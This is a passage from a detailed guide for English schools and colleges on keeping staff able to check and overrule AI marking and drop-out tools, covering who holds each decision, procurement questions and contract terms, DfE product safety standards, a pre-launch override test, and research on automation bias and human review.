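| The decision-maker | The decision about the learner | Gathering facts, drafting the letter | The judgement itself |
| Senior leaders | Which tools staff use, who decides, and whether those people have the training, time and power to do so | Daily management, to an AI lead. Technical and data checks, to specialists. | Responsibility for whether a tool is suitable |
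| Governors or trustees | Finding out whether the arrangements work, and challenging leaders if they do not | Closer monitoring, to a link governor | The board's own accountability |
| The academy trust or college group | Tools it chooses for all its sites, and its legal duties as an organisation | Running a tool at one site, to the head or principal | Its legal duties |
| The supplier | Building and running the tool as the law and the contract require | Parts of the work, to subcontractors | Its own duties under the law and the contract |

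The tutor's responsibility is mainly professional. If a learner complains to the ICO about how the college used her data, the ICO will normally deal with the college, which decided to use the tool. The college can still ask the tutor to explain why he agreed with a flag.

The Department for Education tells senior leaders that they are responsible for making sure that any AI tool they introduce is appropriate and safe, so they cannot pass responsibility for a poor choice to the staff who use it. They can appoint someone to manage AI use from day to day, as The Key's guide for school leaders, *Using AI safely and responsibly*, recommends. But an AI lead who trains staff and keeps the register of AI uses should not decide how to act on every flag, because they do not know, for example, why a catering student missed three Tuesdays. Hampshire's school advisory service, HIAS, suggests that schools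 also define the roles of governors, the data protection officer and the safeguarding lead in their AI policy.

Official advice is less consistent about governors. The National Governance Association wants boards to stay strategic, with leaders drafting the policy and governors needing to understand and evaluate it. The Department for Education suggests that leaders draw up the list of approved tools with the data protection officer, the IT lead and a link governor, reading the suppliers' terms together. A governor who does this will learn a lot about the tools but may find it awkward to challenge a choice they helped to make. It is probably better for the link governor to ask how leaders checked the terms than to check them.

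An academy trust and its schools are one legal organisation. The trust can let a head run a tool, but the trust keeps the legal duties if the tool goes wrong. Suppliers have their own duties, which a provider can extend by contract. Even a supplier with a good product has never met the learner and cannot take over the decision about her.

### What Ofsted found among early adopters

The most detailed official account of how English providers have organised this work is Ofsted's June 2025 study, which the Department for Education commissioned. Between January and February 2025, three inspectors held 21 online interviews of 90 minutes each, usually with one to three people from each provider. The sample included 5 primary schools, 3 secondary schools, a pupil referral unit, 5 academy trusts or college groups, 4 further education colleges and 3 independent schools. Ofsted looked for providers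 whose leaders had supported staff in using generative AI for at least a year. It found them through the department's recommendations, its regional knowledge, its researchers' contacts, other interviewees and a website about AI in education.

Most of these providers had an "AI champion", usually a teacher with some knowledge of technology, who persuaded senior leaders to take AI seriously and helped colleagues to use it. At one college, the champion's half-hour meeting with the principal lasted an hour and a half. Larger colleges and trusts brought data managers, IT managers and curriculum leads together, while small schools tended to set up staff working groups.

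The leaders did not agree on what an AI policy should contain, or on whether to have a separate one. Some added AI to their policies on safeguarding, staff conduct or acceptable use. Several reviewed their policies at least once a term. Two providers had committees that approved AI tools, and at one college the teaching, IT and data protection teams met monthly to consider staff requests.

A committee of this kind decides whether staff may use a tool. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the tool's suggestion about a particular learner, and Ofsted reports much less about that. Leaders told the interviewers that people must check AI output, and most wanted teachers to remain in charge of assessment. The inspectors neither watched anyone check output nor counted how often staff rejected a suggestion.

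The study also cannot show how common these arrangements are, because Ofsted chose enthusiasts and spoke to leaders who had agreed to discuss their work. Nobody interviewed a teacher who had ignored the champion or a learner affected by these arrangements. Ofsted acknowledges that it heard a "top-down view" and that these providers do not represent the majority. The study had no comparison group and did not try to measure AI's effects, so it cannot show that having a champion causes better or safer use. A college can borrow the idea of a monthly approval meeting, but the study does not prove that such meetings catch errors.

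Inspectors in Wales visited all 12 of the country's further education colleges in autumn 2025, so the sample did not favour enthusiastic colleges. Estyn's *Exploring the Potential Artificial Intelligence in Further Education Autumn 2025* (2026) reports that the sector was at an early and uneven stage of adopting AI. This is probably closer to the position of an ordinary English college than the picture from Ofsted's 21 providers.

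### Where the arrangements break down

Official advice repeatedly tells schools to keep a "human in the loop". A policy that says only "a human is always in the loop" does not name who decides. Suppose the catering student's college had this policy. The attendance office forwards Monday's list, assuming that tutors will check it, and the tutor assumes that the office already has. The letter goes out on Wednesday. Two people handled the flag, which satisfies the policy, but neither decided whether the letter should be sent. A principal can test for this by picking one of last week's flags and asking staff separately who could have stopped the letter. If they give different names, the register needs correcting.

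A provider can also name someone who has no power to change the decision. For example, a teacher in her first year might use an AI tool to mark 120 mock exam essays. She is named as the person who decides the marks, but her head of department, worried about consistency, has set up the software so that only he can change them. When a father asks why his daughter has fallen from a grade 6 to a grade 4, the teacher thinks the AI marked the essay too harshly but cannot raise the mark.

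The head of department may have had good reason to be careful. The Department for Education warns leaders that trainees and early-career teachers may not yet know enough to check AI output well. But if he keeps the power to change marks, he is the decision-maker and has to read the essays. If he cannot read all 120, he should let her change the marks and go through a sample with her.

The National Education Union and NASUWT, the two largest teaching unions, want AI to support teachers' professional judgement, not replace it. The government also tells teachers to use their judgement, so the principle alone will not help the new teacher. She needs commitments that her union representative could check in the register, such as the right to change a mark without asking permission and time in her timetable to read the work. Some teachers also fear that they will lose their skills if they rely on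 AI for marking and planning, according to research that Ofsted reviewed.

Time is a difficult subject because many leaders adopt AI to save it. About half of the leaders in Ofsted's study gave teachers' workload as their main reason. One secondary principal wanted office staff to spend less time spell-checking policies and more time ringing and visiting the families of poor attenders. How much time AI frees up for other work is uncertain. The National Governance Association, whose toolkit had support from Google for Education, cites a Google pilot in which teachers each saved ten hours a week. Ofsted cites a trial that found a saving of 25 minutes a week on planning. The two studies covered different work, but a leader who plans for ten hours and gets 25 minutes will be tempted to cut the checking. Checking six drop-out flags at ten minutes each takes a tutor an hour, more than twice the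 saving in the trial. If the register does not record that hour, the tutor will have to check the flags in the evening or accept them unread.

Large organisations also have a problem with tools that a single site cannot switch off. Suppose a trust buys an attendance tool for its 12 schools. One school has a unit for pupils on part-time timetables, and the tool counts their free afternoons as absence. The head can see that the flags are wrong, but only the trust's central team can change the settings, and it reviews the tool every July. Until the next review, her staff have to clear the same flags every Monday.

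The trust has reasons for central control. One trust in Ofsted's study blocked staff access to AI tools until it had tested several of them, which protected all its schools. A central team can also withdraw a dangerous tool from 12 schools in an afternoon. But the register should name the person at the trust who can pause the tool for a single school, and state how quickly that person must reply. It should also let the head hold back the letters while she waits for a reply.

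## Buying and setting up tools that staff can overrule

It is better for a provider to find out before buying an AI tool what staff will be able to do when they disagree with its suggestions. Once the provider has signed a contract and connected the tool to its records, it can request changes but may be unable to insist on them. The head who clears the same wrong flags every Monday does so because her trust bought the attendance tool without asking whether a school could switch it off for one group of pupils.

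### Features to look for

The most important feature is that the software holds each suggestion until a member of staff releases it. At the catering student's college, the letter home should stay in a queue until her tutor sends it, however long he takes. Some tools instead give staff a few days to object and then go ahead. The two designs look alike in a sales demonstration because someone is always at the screen to respond. Safeguarding alerts should reach the safeguarding lead at once, because a child may be in danger. The software should still hold any action that would follow the alert, such as an automatic email to parents, who may be the source of the danger.

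Staff also need to be able to edit a suggestion, not only accept or reject it. A teacher who raises an essay's mark from 14 to 16 out of 20 has to be able to change the comments too, or the pupil will receive comments that explain a mark of 14.

The evidence for a suggestion should be on the same screen. A drop-out flag should appear with the dates of the absences and the reasons recorded for them, and a mark with the pupil's work. The tool's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a mark even if that reason did not affect the mark.

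A tutor's correction has to reach every system that received the original suggestion. An early-warning tool may send its flags to the learner records system, an app for parents and a dashboard for managers. If all three read from one shared record, the tutor's change appears in all of them. If each keeps its own copy, the tool must send the change to each one, and some connections pass on new flags but not corrections. The tool must also keep the change when it next recalculates its flags.

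Staff should be able to switch the tool off for one learner or one class without waiting for the supplier or a central team. The software should then list the learners it no longer covers. Otherwise a tutor may see no flag for one of these learners and assume they are doing well.

Finally, the software should keep both the original suggestion and the final version, with the name of the person who made the change and the time. If it overwrites the original, the college cannot show later that the tutor changed anything. But keeping the original means that a wrong label such as "disengaged" stays on file after the tutor has corrected it. The college can keep the original in a restricted log for checks and complaints, and out of the records that staff use to make decisions about the student.

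These are ordinary requests. Suppliers of high-risk tools in the EU will have to build in ways to override them once Article 14 of the AI Act applies.

### What the product safety standards cover

The main official benchmark in England is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, first published in January 2025 and updated on 19 January 2026. The department wrote them mainly for suppliers but says schools and colleges may find them useful when choosing products. Like the department's policy paper, they cover only generative AI, so they may not apply to drop-out scores. Four of the standards are relevant to whether staff can overrule a suggestion.

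Under *stated purpose*, suppliers should say what a product is for and who should use it, and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". The provider still has to compare that purpose with how its staff use the product. If a supplier describes a chatbot as a lesson-planning tool but teachers use it to mark essays, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover marking.

Under the *monitoring and reporting* standard, products should log what users type and what the AI replies. The standard applies to products that learners use, and the department names personalised learning, digital assistants, writing aids and tools for learner engagement. It does not name marking or administrative tools, but the list is open-ended, so a marking tool that sends feedback directly to pupils could well count. However, a product could fully meet this standard without recording what the teacher did with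 the AI's mark, so providers need to ask for that record.

*Design and testing* also applies to teachers' tools. Suppliers should test with a realistic range of users, test new versions for safety before release, and make sure the product consistently works as intended. The department sets no maximum error rate. It expects suppliers to say when a modification changes a product's uses, but a new model can mark more harshly while its use stays the same, so the provider has to check for itself whether marks have shifted.

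Under *governance*, suppliers should carry out a risk assessment, publish their policies on AI safety decisions and have a formal process for safety complaints. A school can use that process to report a faulty product, but it still needs its own procedure for pupils who dispute a mark.

No standard in the document requires suppliers to let staff correct or overrule a mark, a flag or a draft. The only override function it includes is for screen time. Products should limit how long learners can use them, and teachers should be able to override the limits "with a recorded rationale". A supplier that can build that function can presumably build one for marks. Two other standards give buyers some help. Under the security standard, administrators should be able to set different permissions for different users, which a school needs if it wants a new teacher to be able to change marks. The standard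 on manipulation rules out "unjustified confidence" and designs that trick users into unintended actions. A buyer could cite it against a screen with a large "Accept" button and a "Reject" option hidden in a menu, though the department's examples are mostly about learners.

### Who checks that products comply

The department's training module, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), tells staff always to follow the product safety standards. Teachers cannot test a new model before its release, so they can only choose products that seem to comply. The standards do not provide for an independent body to tell them which products do.

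Compliance has so far been voluntary. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK Conference* (January 2026), the minister welcomed Microsoft, Pearson and the trade body BESA "partnering with us to meet those standards". The government rejected calls to set clear standards for classroom technology through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, according to the campaign group 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

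Buyers therefore depend largely on what suppliers claim about themselves. Teachmate (2026), which sells AI tools for teachers, published a table setting out how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department to develop the standards, so they presumably understand them well, but the table is not an independent check. Oak National Academy, which offers an AI lesson assistant, went further in the title of an article by Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*. Both claims may be true, but a buyer should ask for the test results behind them.

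Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the updated standards. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that current approaches rely on documentation and do not test whether systems work safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits instead. Ten platforms is a small sample, and the institute recommends the kind of work it does, but its description fits a market in which suppliers assess themselves.

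On 10 November 2026 the Department for Education began consulting on a certification scheme that it would run, and it may legally require suppliers to take part if too few join (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). The proposals cover management information systems as well as AI tutoring tools (Tes, 2026, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*), so they could apply to an early-warning module in a college's records system even if it uses no generative AI. Certification will focus on safety requirements. Unless the department adds an override function to them, staff could still be unable to overrule a certified product.

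Independent testing is also available commercially. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched a service that tests finished applications built on large language models, including summarisation tools, for qualities such as factual consistency, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. A good result would be useful evidence of how often a tool's summaries are wrong, but not of whether staff can change them.

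### What the 2026 safeguarding guidance adds

*Keeping Children Safe in Education* is the statutory safeguarding guidance for schools and colleges in England. The 2026 edition, in force since 1 September, adds material on AI and makes the review of filtering and monitoring annual, according to the online safety charity SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*. Filtering blocks harmful content, while monitoring alerts staff to what learners search for or type. According to Tes' *Filtering and Monitoring Review 2026*, a checklist pack for schools, governing bodies should make sure that the responsible senior leader reviews both with the safeguarding lead and IT support, and that someone records the checks. A related technical standard, which the Department for Education updated on 16 September, now asks schools to consider generative AI.

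The annual review is a good time to test whether the safeguarding lead can overrule an alert. She should be able to mark one as false without the software silencing later alerts about the same child. She should also type a worrying phrase into a test account to check that it triggers an alert, because she can only overrule alerts that reach her.

### Questions for the supplier

The law firm Stone King, in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, advises education buyers to understand a product's purpose, safety profile, testing and risk assessment. Buyers also need to know whether staff can overrule the product, for example whether a tutor can clear a flag it has raised. The questions below cover this, and the supplier should answer as many as possible by demonstrating the software.

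| Question | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| What happens if nobody responds to a suggestion? | A demonstration that nothing goes out |
| Who can change a suggestion, and which parts? | The permissions for a class teacher or tutor, not only for an administrator |
| Which systems receive it, and when? | A list of connections, with times, and whether corrections follow the same route |
| Can we switch it off for one learner? | Who at the provider can do it, and how quickly it takes effect |
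| What do you keep after a change? | Both versions, with names and times, in a file the provider can download |
| Which model does the tool use? | The name and version, and the date of the last change |
| How often is it wrong, and for which learners? | Wrong flags and missed learners counted separately, for each group, with the numbers tested |

A single accuracy figure is not enough to answer the last question. Suppose 8% of the college's 1,900 learners leave early, which is 152 people. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about the other 1,748, so it would be 92% accurate. The college needs to know how many of the 152 the tool would have flagged, and how many of its flags would have been wrong. It also needs those figures for disabled learners and other groups that the tool might treat differently.

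### Contract terms

A salesperson's answers are of little use in a dispute unless the contract repeats them. Four terms matter most for overruling:

- **Access to logs.** The provider can download them at any time, and for a fixed period after the contract ends. The supplier keeps them for at least a full academic year.
- **Notice of model changes.** The supplier gives, for example, 30 days' warning and lets the provider pause the tool or delay the change during a marking period.
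- **Error rates by learner group.** The supplier shares what it knows each year, and reports serious faults as soon as it finds them. If it holds no data on disability or ethnicity, it agrees to help the provider work out the rates from the provider's own records.
- **Help in an investigation.** A named contact explains within, say, five working days which data and which version of the model produced a suggestion. The provider may have only a month to answer the learner.

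A supplier may refuse to share error rates, saying they are commercially secret, but that would not excuse the college, just as it did not excuse South Wales Police.

A small primary school cannot rewrite Microsoft's standard terms. It may have more influence if it buys through a trust or with other schools. If the supplier still refuses to change its terms, the school can use the tool only for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as drafting the newsletter.

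### A test with ten suggestions

Before a tool goes live, staff can spend an hour overruling ten of its suggestions and then trace where each change ends up. The example below, for the early-warning tool, uses invented learners in a test copy of the college's systems so that no family receives a letter by mistake.

| What staff do | Where they look afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear a flag | The queue of letters |
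| 2. Clear a flag after the nightly transfer has copied it | The learner records system |
| 3. Clear a flag and wait a week | The next Monday's list |
| 4. Change the reason to "family illness" | The letter and the parents' app |
| 5. Replace the meeting with a phone call | The attendance office's task list |
| 6. Lower a score from high to medium | The managers' dashboard |
| 7. Clear a flag after the letter has gone | The learner's file, and any prompt to send a correction |
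| 8. Clear a flag as the tutor's stand-in | The name in the log |
| 9. Switch the tool off for one learner | Her existing flags and the list of excluded learners |
| 10. Clear a flag by mistake and restore it | Every connected system |

The people who will use the tool should do the test from their normal accounts, because an administrator's account may allow changes that a tutor's does not. They should check the results the same day, the next morning and after the next recalculation. They should also leave an eleventh flag alone and confirm that no letter goes out.

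Suppose eight of the ten changes arrive everywhere they should, but the learner in row 3 is back on the list the next Monday and the parents' app still shows "disengaged" for the learner in row 4. The college should not go live until the supplier has fixed both faults and staff have repeated the test, because each row represents a situation that will occur many times a year.

Passing the test does not prove that every future change will work. If one change in 20 failed at random, all ten test changes would still succeed about 60% of the time, so the ten rows follow different routes through the software instead of repeating the most common one. The test also does not check whether the tool's flags are right.

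### Typical failures

Even in a carefully chosen tool, an "accept all" button can let AI marks through without human review. If a teacher clicks it for 30 mock exam essays, the log records 30 human approvals in the same second. If those marks decide which set each pupil joins, there has been no meaningful human involvement in the decisions about pupils whose essays the teacher never opened. Bulk approval is reasonable for a weekly spelling quiz. For anything more serious, the provider should ask the supplier to remove the button or make it work only on essays the teacher has opened, although opening an essay doesn't prove that the teacher read it.

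A score can also reach a second system before anyone has reviewed it. Suppose a marking tool copies its grades into the school's records every evening. The next morning, the teacher raises one pupil's grade from a 4 to a 5, but the records still show a 4 when the head of year uses them to choose sets, so the pupil ends up in the wrong set. The school can prevent this by having the tool send only grades that a teacher has released, and send them again if they change. IT staff should repeat the ten-suggestion test whenever they connect another system.

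Changes to the model are harder to spot. For example, a school might use the same tool to mark mock exams in November and March, while the supplier switches in January to a new model that gives, on average, three more marks out of 40. No single mark would look wrong, so teachers would have no reason to overrule any. The year group would seem to have improved, and the head of English might credit the new revision programme for the higher marks.

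To detect a change in how the tool marks, the school can keep 20 essays whose marks its teachers have already agreed and run them through the tool before each round of marking. This should clearly show a shift of three marks but may miss a shift of half a mark. It may also miss a shift that affects only pupils who are still learning English, unless the set includes enough of their essays. The supplier may be unable to keep the old model running if another company built it and has withdrawn it. The Department for Education still holds the supplier that deals with the school responsible for standards further up the supply chain. If a change happens halfway through a round of marking, the school can re-mark the earlier essays with the new version or have teachers mark the rest themselves.

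## How often people catch AI errors

A teacher has to notice an error before she can correct it, so a marking tool can have every override function a school asked for and still send out wrong marks. Researchers have tested how well people catch errors, in experiments and on real courses, with widely varying results. People seem to do best when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. But they may correct an error only partly, even when the right answer is easy to work out.

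### Teachers reviewing a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the most direct test in education, an online experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the 5 and others that an AI grading system had. No AI had marked the work, but the researchers used ChatGPT-4o to check that the mistakes resembled those an AI would make.

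The teachers then gave their own mark. A list next to the exercise showed which answers were right, so they only had to count them. Even so, when the suggested 5 was too low, their marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they were told the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they were told it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects and home counties, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, which is 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the suggestion was too high, the gap was about 1.9 points under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that could easily have been chance.

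Goulas and colleagues emphasise that teachers defer more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague. The error that remained, whether the suggested mark was attributed to an AI or a colleague, may matter more to a school. The suggested mark was three points out, and the teachers' own marks were still out by about half of that when the suggestion was harsh and by about 60% when it was generous. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error the generous suggestion caused. Some teachers may have marked too high because they wanted to give credit for effort.

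These averages don't show how many teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it alone, or that all of them moved it halfway. A school would need to respond differently to each case, because in the second every teacher would appear to have acted on the error.

The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain, so they don't justify choosing reviewers by age. A school also can't assume that its keenest AI users check most carefully. Scepticism did not protect the teachers as a group, who were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade and rated it as less able than a colleague.

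The task also differed from a normal evening of marking. Each teacher reviewed one exercise, no pupil's grade depended on it, and each completed survey earned 50 cents for charity. Real essays don't come with a list of which parts are right. Tired teachers may rely on the AI more, although the uncertainty could also make them read more closely.

### What staff do on real courses

Studies of real courses mostly report how often staff change AI suggestions, but don't establish which suggestions were wrong. The largest, *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), used logs from a feedback platform, covering Brazilian classrooms, other courses and earlier controlled studies. GPT-4, and later DeepSeek-V3, drafted 1,349 comments on short written answers, and 117 teachers could send each draft unchanged, edit it or rewrite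 it. They sent 77.8% unchanged, an override rate of about 22%. Nearly half the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth changed at least about two-thirds of theirs.

Borchers and colleagues could not calculate a catch rate because no independent marker judged the drafts. Their results also do not establish that half these teachers were not checking. Before the AI wrote anything, the teacher had already labelled the pupil's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, so the AI was explaining the teacher's own judgement. Many teachers also saw only a few drafts. When they did edit, they often made the feedback shorter and simpler, which suggests that many changes were about style.

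Tutors on a university course in numerical mathematics changed AI marks more often. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), they checked the AI's marks and comments on all 277 submitted solutions and gave the same mark as the AI in 182 cases, or 65.7%. The study treats the tutors' marks as correct. If a tutor accepted a wrong AI mark, that error would count as agreement, so the AI's real accuracy could be lower. A blind re-check of some solutions would have shown by how much.

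People may also rely on AI less as they get used to it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) followed university teaching assistants through four homework assignments. They used AI drafts in 54% of their feedback overall, but this share fell from about 60% to 34% over the semester, and they also rated the drafts as less useful over time. They may have become better at judging the drafts, but they also gave less feedback of any kind as the semester went on, so they may have been losing interest.

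In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants in another large undergraduate course said they made their own judgement first and then used the AI's suggestions as a second opinion. They appreciated that the AI found student mistakes they had overlooked, but one said it could also lead them to miss mistakes: "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Staff could likewise overlook a learner whom a drop-out tool fails to flag.

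The evidence from real teaching therefore consists mainly of override rates and interviews, while the best evidence about known errors comes from an online exercise. Every teacher in the Greek study saw a suggested mark, leaving a gap that two newer experiments could fill. *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), compares the marks of teachers with and without access to AI. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* also includes teachers who see no AI mark, which would show how much a suggested mark changes the marks the other teachers give.

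### Evidence from recruitment, banking and child protection

Critics of human oversight rely mostly on research from outside education. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews studies of how people work with algorithms in government and elsewhere, and concludes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably oversee the algorithms. Green also objects that oversight policies give a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a poor tool and harder to hold its supplier accountable. For example, a college might respond to every complaint about its drop-out tool by saying that "a tutor always checks".

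A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

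The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. Following the discriminatory AI may not have been careless, because participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well, and that AI was more accurate, at about 91% against 85% in the researchers' own tests.

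People did better in a real child-protection service. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that gave hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call about a child. If the child's risk of being taken into care scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later found that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, making some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. It analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

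Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled that way because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Staff had not just been guessing, since the social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

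The tool's errors were often small, and the corrected score is itself only a prediction, so these figures are not exact catch rates. But staff who were free to disagree with a faulty tool did so more often when it was wrong, even where disagreeing meant asking a supervisor.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because the hotline staff had more information to check the AI against. The recruiters and bankers saw only the facts about each applicant that the AI had been given. The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which showed the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well. Like the hotline staff, the catering student's tutor has information that the drop-out tool lacks, because he knows that her mother is in hospital. A teacher who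 reviews an AI mark on an anonymous essay has no such advantage unless she reads the essay properly.

### Why people miss errors

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Goulas and colleagues think it affected the Greek teachers, who saw a 5 before they chose a mark. If so, making a judgement before seeing the AI's should help. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, tested this with 59 trainee teachers, who each predicted the final grades of 25 students from information such as earlier grades and absences. Half saw the AI's prediction first, and half made their own first and could then revise it. The two groups made errors of similar size overall, and those who judged first were less confident. The study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and predicting a grade is a different task from marking an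 essay.

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente et al. (2025) asked 86 medical students to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease. Some got advice from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. They made more errors on those samples than students who had no advice, and kept doing so after the researchers took the AI away. Similarly, a teacher who has spent a term with a tool that marks long essays too generously might start marking them too generously herself, and she would then miss the problem in her blind re-check.

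Automation bias includes both acting on a tool's wrong suggestion and failing to act when the tool gives no warning. A tutor who never rings a struggling learner because the tool didn't flag them is relying too much on it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Other research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise suggests that people rely more on a tool when they are short of time or the task is complex, and both apply to a tutor with sixty flags to check on a Monday.

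Staff may also worry about being blamed for disagreeing. If a tutor clears a flag and the student leaves, the log shows the tutor's name next to the decision, whereas a tutor who accepts the flag has followed the procedure even if the letter upsets the student's family. There is less direct evidence for this than for the effect of effort. In Allegheny County, the share of the highest-risk cases that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool. Fear of overruling it could explain some of the rise, but so could better information about those families. Accountability can also make people more careful, and earlier research found that it reduced automation bias. It therefore probably matters whether staff expect to answer for the outcome or only for departing from the AI's advice.

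People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Reading an essay is slower than scanning a picture, so the same figures will not apply to marking. But a teacher who has agreed with the last 80 AI marks has good reason to expect to agree with the next one, and she may read it less carefully.

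Teachers are likely to catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as the tool improves. If they caught 80% when errors were common, the school cannot assume that they will still catch 80% after an update makes errors rare. Fewer wrong marks may still reach pupils, because there are fewer to begin with. But the remaining errors will be harder to find, and a larger share of the marks that teachers change will have been right already.

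### When overruling makes results worse

So far, overruling a suggestion has mostly counted as a success if the AI was wrong. But people also overrule correct suggestions, and their judgement is an imperfect standard for judging the AI. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites extensive evidence that teachers' marks can reflect racial or gender bias, and suggests using AI to find inconsistent marking rather than treating human marks as infallible.

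AI can come close to human markers on some exams. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared several fairly small language models with two human graders on two computer science exams, taken by 114 and 208 students. On the exam marked out of 35, most models' marks were on average within two points of the two graders' average. The study concluded that on both exams most models did better than a human grader and the rest did about as well. A grader who changed an AI mark on these exams because it differed from her own might well move it further from the mark that two people would have agreed on.

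Long essays are harder for AI to mark. Researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, according to *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* in Times Higher Education. The AI usually gave higher average marks than people did, and in one case the two marks differed by 40 points out of 100. It marked weak essays too generously and strong ones too harshly. The University of Cambridge describes the same tendency towards middling marks in a study of essays from three English universities, where every AI tested marked solid first-class essays several points too low on average. Newer models may do better, but a lecturer who raises an AI mark on an outstanding essay is more likely to be right than one who changes the mark on an average essay by two points.

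*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

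*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later review that updates itself as new experiments appear, puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did nearly all the work, including selecting the studies and extracting their results, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Both reviews set a demanding standard by comparing the combination with the better performer. A school often does not know in advance whether its teachers or its tool will mark a particular set of essays better.

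A tool's accuracy affects whether review helps. In an invented example, a tool marks 1,000 essays and teachers review them all. They catch 80% of errors when errors are common and 50% when they are rare, and in both cases they wrongly change 3% of the correct marks.

| | Less accurate tool | More accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks before review | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong marks that teachers correct | 160 | 10 |
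| Wrong marks that teachers leave | 40 | 10 |
| Right marks that teachers make wrong | 24 | 29 |
| Wrong marks after review | 64 | 39 |

Review removes about two-thirds of the errors from the less accurate tool but nearly doubles the errors from the more accurate one. It reduces errors only if teachers correct more wrong marks than they create. If teachers correct half the errors and wrongly change 3% of the correct marks, review helps only if the tool gets more than about 6% of marks wrong.

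The calculation treats every error as equally serious, but a school would not. Correcting one mark that wrongly put a pupil in the bottom set could outweigh several needless one-mark changes elsewhere. The school could also improve the result with the same tool if teachers changed a mark only when they could justify the change from the pupil's work, since that should reduce the 3%.

When people overrule an AI, they can introduce unfairness as well as errors. Gaudeul and colleagues found that some participants departed from a fair AI's advice in ways that suited their own preferences, and that the AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. If a college's tutors clear flags mainly for learners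 they get on with, other learners will receive formal letters more often, even if the tool treats everyone alike.

Involving people in automated decisions can be useful even when it makes the decisions less accurate. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement reduced accuracy but made people more willing to use the automated system. Similarly, parents may accept AI marks more readily if a teacher reviews them, even if the review adds errors.

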